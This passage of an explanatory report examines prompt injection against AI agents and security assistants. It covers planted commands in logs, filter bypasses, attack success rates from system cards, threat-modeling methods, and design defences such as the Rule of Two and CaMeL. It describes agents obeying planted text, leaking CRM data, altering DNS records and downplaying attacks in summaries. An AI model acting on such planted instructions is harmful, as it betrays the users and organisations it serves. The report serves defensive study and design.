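Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell filters that check text for planted instructions. Shah tested these filters and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI on the 32 texts with planted commands. Microsoft's filter and ProtectAI's classifier each detected one, and Google's filter detected none. ProtectAI's classifier also flagged a harmless text. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never checked the logs.

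The filters did detect the same instructions outside the logs. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted command look like normal operations. Microsoft's classifier similarly missed the instructions in the EchoLeak email.

Shah says that checking the agent's commands before they ran worked better, because dangerous commands have recognizable patterns. But the paper gives no detection rates for this.

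Shah reported the results to Google, whose reward program for researchers replied that such bypasses were "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is." Google may still improve the filter, but customers can't assume it will treat a missed injection as a vulnerability.

### What a result of zero can rule out

Sonnet 4.6 ran the planted command in none of its 160 active trials. If the trials were independent and its true rate were *p*, the probability that it would never run the command would be (1 − *p*)^160. That probability is about 20 percent for a true rate of 1 percent, about 4 percent for a rate of 2 percent, and less than one in 3,000 for a rate of 5 percent. Shah's 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 2.3 percent.

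Even if the true success rate were 2 percent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials were not fully independent, because each text appeared five times. GPT-4o, for example, refused one text every time and obeyed another every time. If every text either always worked or never did, the repetitions would add no information, and Shah would have only 32 observations. Zero successes in 32 gives an upper limit of about 11 percent, so the appropriate limit for Sonnet 4.6 is probably between 2.3 and 11 percent.

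Neither limit applies to a text written by somebody else or to an agent built differently. The interval covers chance variation between repetitions of this test, and no number of repetitions would show how the model responds to a better attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with one of the company's recent models, makes a similar point about its own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

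### Assistants that advise security staff

Many companies have a security operations center, where analysts watch for break-ins. These analysts increasingly use AI assistants to sort alerts, summarize incidents and suggest responses. An attacker can try to make the assistant call an attack harmless by planting text for it in the same web request that carries the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how often GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, obeys instructions planted in logs. They generated artificial logs and asked the model to label each one, summarize it or recommend a response. Each combination of task, attack and defense used 200 logs, and the researchers planted text in the 120 that recorded an attack.

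There were four types of planted text. A direct override is an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, and a persona hijack is text falsely attributed to someone in authority. Context manipulation imitates trusted material, such as an analyst's notes, and obfuscated text makes an instruction look encoded. The table shows how often each type succeeded when the assistant had no defenses.

| | Labeling | Summarizing | Recommending a response |
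|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct override** | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| **Persona hijack** | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| **Context manipulation** | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| **Obfuscated text** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Planted text succeeded most often when the model was summarizing logs. It counted as successful if the summary left out the attack recorded in the log, played it down or concluded that nothing was wrong. In one example, the model described a log containing an obvious SQL injection as "routine application traffic". The obfuscated texts never had this effect, which suggests that the model summarized attacks properly when it did not follow the planted text.

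When context manipulation worked, the model's summaries left out or softened the important part but almost never included an explicit "benign" label. A monitoring system that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all the failures.

The success of persona hijacks fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models tend to assign text to whichever role it sounds like. The failure of direct overrides was less expected. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that undefended direct overrides would succeed 92 percent of the time at labeling, but the actual rate was zero. A company that tested its assistant only with direct overrides, the best-known type of attack, could therefore miss a weakness to persona hijacks.

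The researchers tried three defenses. The first marked log fields as untrusted data, the second also removed suspicious phrases, and the third marked the fields and restricted the model's answer to a few fixed choices. The average attack success rate fell from 26.6 percent with no defense to 11.8 percent with the third. That average understates the risk because it includes two types of planted text that rarely worked, and an attacker would choose a type that works. Against the third defense, the best attack still succeeded 33 percent of the time when the model was labeling, 38 percent when it was summarizing and 20 percent when it was recommending a response.

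Limiting the model to fixed answers also made one result worse. In the labeling task, marking the fields cut the success rate of persona hijacks from 68 to 15 percent, but adding the limit raised it to 33 percent. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model accepts the false claim before it chooses an answer, and that having few options then favors the attacker. They did not test that explanation separately.

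These figures come from one small model and artificial logs, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but they give a first measure of the risk that remains when an assistant has no tools.

### Why LogJack and Tenet got such different results

LogJack found that Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command in 160 trials, while Tenet reported nine successes in ten against Claude Code running the same model. Luck cannot explain the difference, because a true success rate of 90 percent would practically never produce 160 failures, and even a rate of 11 percent would almost never produce nine successes in ten.

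The results most likely differ because the attacks differed in quality. Shah's zero is an average over 32 texts that were written in advance and given to every model, with none adapted to Sonnet 4.6. Tenet revised its text in response to the target's refusals until it worked, and its nine out of ten is the success rate of that final version.

Results from Anthropic suggest that the success rate of attacks can depend heavily on the attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Sonnet 5, the successor to Sonnet 4.6, against two automated attackers in the same 40 coding scenarios. The older attacker succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts. The newer one, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks, succeeded in 19.5 percent. In the document reporting these results, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt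 injection attacks on AI systems* likewise says that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

The agents also differed. LogJack gave the model a few sentences of instructions and five tools. Claude Code has much longer instructions, and Tenet connected it to real services. These differences could make a model easier or harder to mislead. A full agent may read more outside text and have more ways to act on it, but its maker can add detectors that check incoming text and outgoing commands. It is unclear which of these detectors were active in Tenet's test.

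In other tests, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. Sonnet 4.6 also did badly outside LogJack. VentureBeat reports that 50.7 percent of attacks on it succeeded in a browser without safeguards. In an earlier version of that test, described in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, the rate was 55.4 percent without safeguards and 4.1 percent with them.

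The two teams may also have counted successes differently. Tenet's agent treated a false security finding as real and tried to fix it by changing DNS records. Shah's main measure would not have counted a LogJack agent that reached the attacker's goal with a command it had worded itself. Sonnet 4.6 ran some dangerous command in 19.4 percent of trials, and some of those trials could be such cases, though Shah describes the commands as the model's own steps for investigating or repairing the fault.

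The two results are therefore compatible. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to try Tenet's text in Shah's test and Shah's texts in Claude Code. Shah did not test any production agents. For a company deciding what an agent may do, Tenet's result matters more, because an attacker can buy the same agent and practice on it. LogJack is more useful for comparing models, because it tested all eight on the same texts.

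### How well current models resist

Most of these models are now out of date. Anthropic followed Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, which it reports resists prompt injection better. Developers publish such results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026.

It includes an outside benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to its public competitions. Dziemian (2026) describes one such competition, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and some attacks succeeded against every model. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1 percent chance of success with one attempt and 1.0 percent with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 9.2 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash,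 the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent against most others.

That is a large improvement on the weaker models in LogJack, but scores on this benchmark are hard to compare over time. The Decoder reported in July that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0 percent after fifteen attempts. The September card lists 4.8 percent for the same model, after Anthropic added more scenarios and attacks and changed how it ran the test.

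Anthropic's coding tests use an attacker that trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The last column shows the share when detectors also check tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
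| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one, so a buyer who saw only one column could choose the wrong model. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and risk being detected if they keep trying. That argument is reasonable for a company's private set-up but weaker for a widely sold coding agent.

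The Fable 5.1 figures also partly describe another model. When a request looks like a possible cyberattack, Anthropic's software passes it to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no detectors, this happened to about 64 percent of requests. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The software may have passed on the most dangerous requests, though, so Fable 5.1 might not have done as well with the full set.

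Fable 5.1 did better in other settings. When it controlled a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a browser, across 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 2.6 percent of attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. By the same arithmetic as before, zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 3 percent of similar scenarios.

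Anthropic has released several models since then, most recently Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. This improvement may matter more for logs than the largest models' results, because companies have a lot of log text and good reason to process it cheaply.

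OpenAI tests its models with its own automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05 percent for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. OpenAI says the newer GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" than Sol. These figures can't be used to rank Sol against Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different attackers and tasks. TechRepublic notes that the percentages are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

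Developers also choose which results to emphasize. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic's earlier system card reported weaker protection against prompt injection under a reassuring headline. It found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

The Fable 5.1 tests cover coding, tool use, computer screens and browsers, but they don't report a separate result for logs. A low attack success rate in those settings would not show whether an assistant reports logs accurately. University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) points out that the usual tests check whether the model carried out the planted instruction and whether its answer remained useful. A model could do well on the first check by ignoring the whole suspicious log entry, even though that entry may be the evidence an analyst most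 needs.

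## How published threat-modeling methods handle an added assistant

A company has to examine its own system, usually with a threat model, to find out whether strangers can write in the fields its assistant will read. The language model's test scores don't show this. The best-known threat-modeling methods are older than language models, but they still suit an assistant fairly well if the team includes it in the system diagram.

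### The four questions

Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft for years and now teaches it, includes "What are we working on?" among his four questions to focus a team on its current piece of work. He avoids "What are we building?" because it suggests that the team must analyze the whole product, including parts it finished long ago. Those parts are hard to change, and a team that keeps reopening old decisions makes slow progress.

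This advice is risky when the current work is an assistant. A team might answer that it is working on an agent for salespeople and leave out the web form, since nobody is changing the form. But the form was safe partly because of who read its contents, and the agent changes who reads them. Shostack recognizes the general problem. When separate teams build a mobile app and its servers, he wants each to concentrate on its own part, but says that ideally they would work together to find threats to the whole. He also warns that as analysts include more of the surrounding system, they can act on a smaller proportion of what they find.

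A team can respect both concerns by treating everything the assistant reads as part of the current work. It only has to ask whether each field is still safe now that the assistant reads it, without re-examining how the form stores text or checks for database commands. It can often make any necessary changes in the assistant and leave the old software alone.

The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately free of jargon so that people without security training can answer it. A salesperson who has never heard of prompt injection could still point out that prospects sometimes write strange things in the form.

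A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to somebody else. Salesforce's first response to PipeLeak was close to a transfer, because it left customers to decide whether an agent's emails needed approval. A vendor can reasonably transfer some risks to customers, but only if they know that they now carry them.

The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram and found some threats. Shostack later extended it to cover whether the team had fixed the problems and whether its members would do the exercise again.

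### STRIDE, one element at a time

STRIDE gives more structure to the question of what can go wrong. Each of its six threats violates a property that a secure system should have. The examples below apply these threats to the invented ticket system after the company adds an assistant.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Spoofing** | Authentication | A customer writes a ticket that the assistant takes for a colleague's message |
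| **Tampering** | Integrity | The assistant changes an account because a stranger's ticket told it to |
| **Repudiation** | Nonrepudiation, or being able to show who did what | The audit log names the support worker as the person who changed the account |
| **Information disclosure** | Confidentiality | The assistant emails customer records to an outsider |
| **Denial of service** | Availability | A ticket sends the assistant into endless searches, and other workers have to wait |
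| **Elevation of privilege** | Authorization | A stranger without a login benefits from the assistant's access |

For each element in the diagram, the team considers the threats that usually affect that kind of element. In Hernan and colleagues' version, a running program can suffer all six types of threat. Data stores and data flows can suffer tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while people and outside services can be involved in spoofing and repudiation.

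Suppose the team does this with the old diagram, which has no assistant. It considers tampering with the ticket database, but customers who submit tickets are allowed to write there. It considers tampering with data on its way from the form, but nobody has altered that data. It also considers whether customers might lie about who they are, and decides that support workers can deal with that. None of these checks catches the planted instruction. It belongs under elevation of privilege, but that threat applies only to programs, and the diagram leaves out the assistant.

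The same weakness appears with logs. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, a 2008 paper on the company's methods, Shostack explains that Microsoft's analysts worried that somebody might delete a log or deny what it recorded. Tenable's attack on Google's logging service involved neither. The service accurately recorded the stranger's request, and the assistant then read the record.

Once the assistant is on the diagram, the team has to consider all six threats to it. But the team still needs some idea of how an outsider could gain the assistant's privileges. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tell engineers to look up how each technology they use has failed in the past.

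### Where an old diagram misleads

Hernan and colleagues say a diagram should show a reader for every data store. On an old diagram of a sales system, that reader is a salesperson looking at a screen. The diagram was accurate when drawn, and adding an agent gives nobody an obvious reason to redraw it, because the form's code stays the same and a different team may have built the agent, or a customer may have switched it on in a settings menu.

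One of Microsoft's checks was whether the final diagram matched the final code. The form's old diagram would pass because it matches the form's code. Shostack's paper listed automatically comparing diagrams with code as an unsolved research problem. Even a good solution could miss a connection that exists only in an administrator's settings.

The diagram can also mislead readers about who wrote the data. Hernan and colleagues correctly point out that a program must always write the text to disk. For a web server's log, that program is the server. But a team that records only "web server" will overlook the stranger who wrote the User-Agent field. Each field therefore needs two entries, one for the program that saves it and one for the people whose words it can contain.

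Trust boundaries cause a similar problem. The flow from the sales database to the vendor's own agent may lie entirely inside the boundary. Hernan and colleagues discuss an internal flow of this kind and report two opinions. One is that it needs no attention because everything inside is trusted, and the other is that anything can fail. They give most of the effort to the flows that outsiders can reach. That was sensible for their example, but it would give the flow into the agent a lower priority, even though that flow carries text written by strangers, just as the form does.

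In his 2008 paper, Shostack writes that data that has passed a check is "trusted for some set of purposes" and not in general. He wanted a way to write those purposes down so that tools could use them, and presented this as another open problem. A team can do a simple version by hand, such as writing "for a salesperson to read" beside the Description field on the diagram. Anyone connecting an agent would then see that they were about to use the text for something else.

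### What newer guidance adds

Most of the newer guidance supplies the knowledge that Hernan and colleagues told engineers to look for, namely how this technology fails.

The nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the third version, published on August 4, 2026, ranks prompt injection first, as before, and disclosure of sensitive information second. "Excessive agency", which means a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. This may be the most useful entry for a team adding an assistant, because the team can compare each of the assistant's tools with the task it is meant to do.

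The ranking of prompt injection relies heavily on expert opinion. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026) that this edition tested that opinion against thousands of real incidents. By incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop it, so that few clear cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used prompt injection, or if investigators recorded a leak without finding the planted instruction that caused it. OWASP gives much the same advice as the NCSC, which is to assume that planted instructions will eventually get past the model and to limit the damage. That advice applies whichever explanation is correct.

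In December 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate list of risks for agents. It includes hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, abusing its identity, poisoning its memory and exploiting messages between agents. Sentry's agent passing a planted finding to Cursor is an example of the last risk. A team could miss this risk if it analyzed each agent separately.

A list of risks is a good reminder, but a team could discuss all ten entries without noting who can fill in the Description field. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a fuller procedure called MAESTRO. A team divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, the data, the agent's software, and the other agents and services around it, then looks for threats within each layer and across layers. Looking across layers suits these attacks because the text is in the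 data layer and the harm happens through a tool. A company that has bought an assistant may struggle with some of the other layers because only the vendor knows how they work.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems, such as indirect prompt injection, and includes case studies. It is more useful for describing attacks consistently than for finding out whether a particular product is vulnerable to them. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP has mapped its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS. The mapping saves work for companies that already use one of those frameworks, but it adds no information about their own systems.

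In Microsoft's general guidance, a team starts by describing what the system does, the roles of the people and systems that interact with it, and the data it processes and stores. For a sales system, this description would include prospects who fill in forms and records that salespeople use, but the team could complete it without connecting the prospects to the records. Microsoft's older guidance for machine learning concentrates on people tampering with the data that a model learns from, but an assistant can also be misled by a ticket that was never part of its training data.

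The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI, revised in 2025, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker can control. One category covers control of documents or web pages that a model will read while in use. A team using this category has to consider which of its own records an outsider could have written.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* distinguishes between attacks typed into a chat, attacks in content that the model reads, and attacks on the model's tools. The division is simple, but a team that ignored it and tested only the chat box would miss nearly every attack on an assistant described so far.

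The UK government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles. One calls for threat modeling, including when somebody adds or changes a setting. Switching on an assistant changes a setting, so the provision covers cases where nobody redraws the system diagram afterward.

The British code and the OWASP lists aren't independent. The OWASP GenAI Security Project says its guidelines supported the code. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on NIST's website, is by one of the leaders of OWASP's list for agents, who also wrote the guide to implementing the code. Agreement between the code and the lists is therefore weaker confirmation than it might seem.

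| Guidance | What the team writes down | Does that include who can write each field? |
|---|---|---|
| **Shostack's four questions** | The current work, what could go wrong, the response, and how well the exercise went | Only if somebody raises it |
| **STRIDE** | A diagram, and the threats to each element | The writer of each data store, but not of each field |
| **Microsoft's opening questions** | Functions, people and systems involved, and data | Not directly |
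| **OWASP's list for language models** | Which of ten risks apply | Not as a separate step |
| **OWASP's list for agents** | Which of ten agent risks apply | Not as a separate step |
| **MAESTRO** | Threats within and between seven layers | Only if somebody raises it under data |
| **MITRE ATLAS** | The techniques an attacker might use | No |
| **NIST's taxonomy** | What an attacker wants, knows and controls | Partly, through the content an attacker controls |
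| **The British code** | Threats and responses, reviewed when settings change | Not as a separate step |

A team could easily add the missing column to any of these methods. A small ticket system would require listing perhaps a dozen fields, but for an assistant that searches a whole company's email and files, listing every field would be impractical, so the team would have to use broad groups such as "mail from outside" and "documents shared by customers".

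### The Salesforce lead form, before and after

In ForcedLeak, a lead form submitted by a stranger made a Salesforce agent leak other leads' email addresses. It is a good test case because the flaw is fixed and well documented. The table compares the form before and after a company connected an agent.

| | Before the agent | After the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Writers** | Anyone who could open the lead form | The same people |
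| **Triggers** | A salesperson opened the lead | An employee asked the agent to deal with the lead |
| **Permissions** | The form could add a record, and the salesperson decided what else to look up | The agent could query CRM records, including other leads, and put images in its answers |
| **Outbound channels** | Messages that the salesperson chose to send | Also the address of an image that the employee's browser requested from an approved domain |
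| **Old assumptions** | A person would read the Description field and judge it | The agent could treat the same field as part of its task |

Only the row for writers is unchanged. A reviewer who checked just the form would have found the same public page and fields, and had little reason to look further.

The team would probably have learned the most by asking who writes to each data store and who reads from it, the question behind Hernan and colleagues' rule. If the team had updated its answer for the table of leads, the diagram would have shown a stranger writing to the table and an agent with CRM access reading from it. A reviewer could recognize that combination as worrying without knowing anything about AI.

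Under STRIDE's elevation of privilege category, the team would next have asked whether someone who can only fill in the form could use the agent to get anything they couldn't open themselves. To answer yes, the team would have needed to know that models can follow instructions in the data they read. Greshake and colleagues had published this finding in 2023, two years before Noma reported ForcedLeak.

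OWASP's entry on excessive agency would have drawn attention to the agent's permissions. An agent that answers one prospect's questions rarely needs the email addresses of other prospects. Asking what access the agent needs is useful because a team can act on the answer without knowing how an attack would work.

The route by which data left would have been harder to find. Information disclosure is one of the threats to consider for the agent, but an engineer reviewing the agent's tools would have found none that sent data to strangers. To find the route, the engineer would have had to know that a browser requests images automatically. Rehberger's demonstration had made that public in 2023, but it was more specialized knowledge.

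Salesforce had evidently considered the risk from images, since it restricted them to approved domains. The team could have used STRIDE to find the lapsed registration by drawing each approved domain as an outside service and asking, under spoofing, whether the intended organization still owned it. Few people would check a long list by hand, but a short program could check the registrations every day.

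Salesforce and its customers could each have filled in only part of the table. Salesforce knew how its pages displayed images and which domains it had approved. Each customer knew who received the form and which tools it had given the agent. Both parts matter because a team that listed only images under outbound channels would have missed PipeLeak, which used the agent's email tool.

All of this is easier with hindsight, because anyone who knows the flaw can pick the questions that lead to it. A fairer test would give the old diagram and a description of the agent to engineers who had never heard of ForcedLeak, and compare how many found the problem with each method.

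### Scanners that look for prompt injection

Some of these checks are now being added to tools that programmers already use. GitHub's CodeQL examines a program's code without running it and traces data from where outsiders can supply it to where it could do harm. In July 2026, GitHub announced that CodeQL 2.26.0 included a query for system prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. The system prompt contains an assistant's standing instructions, so outsiders' text should not end up in it.

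The same release added certain parameters of C# web pages to CodeQL's list of places where outsiders' data can enter, so CodeQL can find SQL injection through them. Such a scanner therefore depends on a list of what outsiders can write, much like a threat model. GitHub maintains the list for common programming frameworks, but it can't know that a particular company's ticket database contains text written by customers.

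In October 2026, GitHub added a feature called AI applications scanning. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, which documents a related product, says the feature detects risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. A company that turns on the related product still has to enable AI applications scanning separately.

Code scanning suits companies that write their own assistants. It is less useful to a company that buys an assistant and connects it to existing data through a settings menu, because there may be no new code to scan. Even when there is code, some of the important facts are outside it. In GitLost, a scanner could have detected from the workflow file that an agent read issues and posted comments, but not how many private repositories the agent could open, which depended on the token the maintainer had added.

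Engineers can also practice attacks safely on FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable, simulated financial services application from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). It includes several agents with working tools.

### Incidents without catalogue numbers

Teams often learn how a technology fails from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but this works less well for assistants. Only one of the eight major incidents in OWASP's AI security round-up for January 1 to April 11, 2026 had received a CVE number.

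OWASP selected those incidents and says the round-up is not exhaustive, so one in eight is not a reliable rate. Some of the cases also have little to do with adding an assistant to existing software. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one in which intruders used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into Mexican government agencies and expose about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data.

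The low count still makes sense, because a CVE number normally identifies a flaw in a particular product. According to SC Media, many of the risks in the round-up came from excessive permissions, poor configuration or the design of the system. For example, an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform had default permissions so broad that it could extract credentials and reach other cloud resources. When a company causes such a problem by combining products unsafely, there may be no single product to list. PipeLeak and GitLost had no CVE number when researchers disclosed them, while ShareLeak and EchoLeak did.

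A company that follows only CVE notices will therefore miss many of the cases most relevant to its threat model. This gap may also affect threat-modeling methods. Shostack explained in a 2008 paper that STRIDE per element grew out of an analysis of CVE entries and of reports to Microsoft's security team, and that it focused on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. He suggested that other organizations might extend or replace its list of threats. Anyone who now updates that list from CVE entries alone would leave out most unsafe combinations of permissions.

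OWASP's later round-ups may be a better source for this purpose. The July to September 2026 round-up matches each incident to the two OWASP lists and gives CVE numbers where they exist. In the April to June round-up, OWASP advises defenders to "preserve input provenance", which means recording where each piece of text came from. An assistant's software would need such a record to treat a stranger's words differently from an employee's.

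### Evidence that threat modeling reduces incidents

Practitioners report that threat modeling finds flaws. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), an employee describes about nine months of customer engagements. Each included at least one threat model, and every one revealed insecure design. Hernan and colleagues write that their method nearly always exposed a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later.

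These reports come from experienced people and cover many real products, and there is no reason to doubt them. But they count flaws found, not attacks prevented, and they have no comparison group. An expert who spent as long reading the code or attacking the system might have found as many flaws. The people who wrote the reports also developed, taught or sold the methods they describe.

Those who publish threat-modeling methods are fairly open about the methods' limits. Hernan and colleagues say there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. When a reviewer of his 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, Shostack replied, "I make no such claim", and defended them only as useful. He also listed what to measure, and why, as a research question. Practitioners later wrote a statement of principles, the Threat Modeling Manifesto's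 *What is threat modeling?*, which is not tied to any method and which they describe as a collection of ideas.

Microsoft also says that its threat modeling tool lets designers find problems while they are still cheap to fix, which "greatly reduces the total cost of development". That is plausible, but a company could save this money and still suffer just as many attacks.

Better evidence would be hard to collect. Companies that make threat models probably take more care over security anyway, so simply comparing them with other companies would make threat modeling look more effective than it is. Serious incidents are also rare at any one company, and prevented thefts leave no record. Shostack suggests tracking whether security tests, outside researchers and incident reports reveal fewer or less severe problems over time. A company could do that for its assistants, although improvements in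 the AI models might also explain a decline.

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a single, ambiguous case. GitHub had published a threat model for the product before Noma disclosed GitLost, and the product's default permissions would have prevented the leak. But the token that gave the agent wider access changed the system that GitHub had analyzed. Whoever added the token would have had to ask again what could go wrong in order to notice the danger.

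## Design restrictions that limit the damage

A careful threat model will often show that strangers can write in some field the assistant reads. Filters alone have failed to stop attackers who adapt to them. Developers can instead assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model, and use ordinary code to restrict what the model can do afterwards.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can use planted text to steal data only from an agent that has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) therefore advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three.

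Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such flaws, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, mostly by closing the outbound channel. These fixes don't protect customers who combine tools themselves, because each vendor controls only its own tool. An email connector already supplies private data and strangers' text, so adding any tool that can request a web address opens an outbound channel and completes the trifecta.

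The idea is easy to apply, since a manager can check for the three abilities without knowing how a language model works. But it covers only theft, not harms such as the changed setting in the Cloudflare attack. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledges this gap and welcomes a rule from Meta that covers it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

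- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a setting or an account. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The agent in the Cloudflare attack had all three, because it read strangers' text, had access to the company's DNS records and could change them. Under the rule, the change would have needed approval.

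Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam containing planted instructions. Its developer could remove its exposure to untrusted input by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict its outgoing messages, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Limiting the senders probably protects less than it seems to, since a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message.

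An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it could research a question on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. He points out that an agent can do harm by changing things in response to untrusted text, even without access to private data. A reviewer of Cline's issue workflow might also have counted only those two properties and approved it, because its permissions did not show the cache it shared with the release job. The rule therefore works only if the team knows everything the agent can reach. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

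### Six patterns for building an agent

The Rule of Two specifies which combinations to avoid, but not how to build a useful agent without them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do it. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

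| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Action selector** | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if the text is in those results |
| **Plan, then execute** | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| **Map-reduce** | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
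| **Dual LLM** | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| **Code, then execute** | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes outside text to models without tools | Change the values that the program handles |
| **Context minimization** | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence whatever the software kept, such as a database query |

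Context minimization addresses planted text in the user's own request, which the user may have copied from a website without noticing. The other patterns mainly address planted text in the data.

A fixed plan could have stopped PipeLeak, in which text in one lead made a Salesforce agent email out many other leads. If the agent had planned only to open one lead and draft a summary, the text could have distorted the summary but could not have added a bulk search or an email.

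How much a pattern reduces an assistant's usefulness depends on the job. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to reduce it only a little, because incoming mail should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. For a coding agent, their safest design has a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters, so the agent never receives the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

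A plan also protects less if its steps are broad. In one case study, an assistant that organizes files commits in advance to one command for finding files and another for moving them. Planted text could still influence which files it finds and where it puts them. The researchers therefore recommend combining patterns and building agents for particular applications. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models.

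### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design. Suppose a support worker asks an assistant to summarize a customer's ticket and email the summary to the warehouse manager. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

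1. A planning model receives the worker's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, gets a summary and emails it to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and stores the text in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns a summary.
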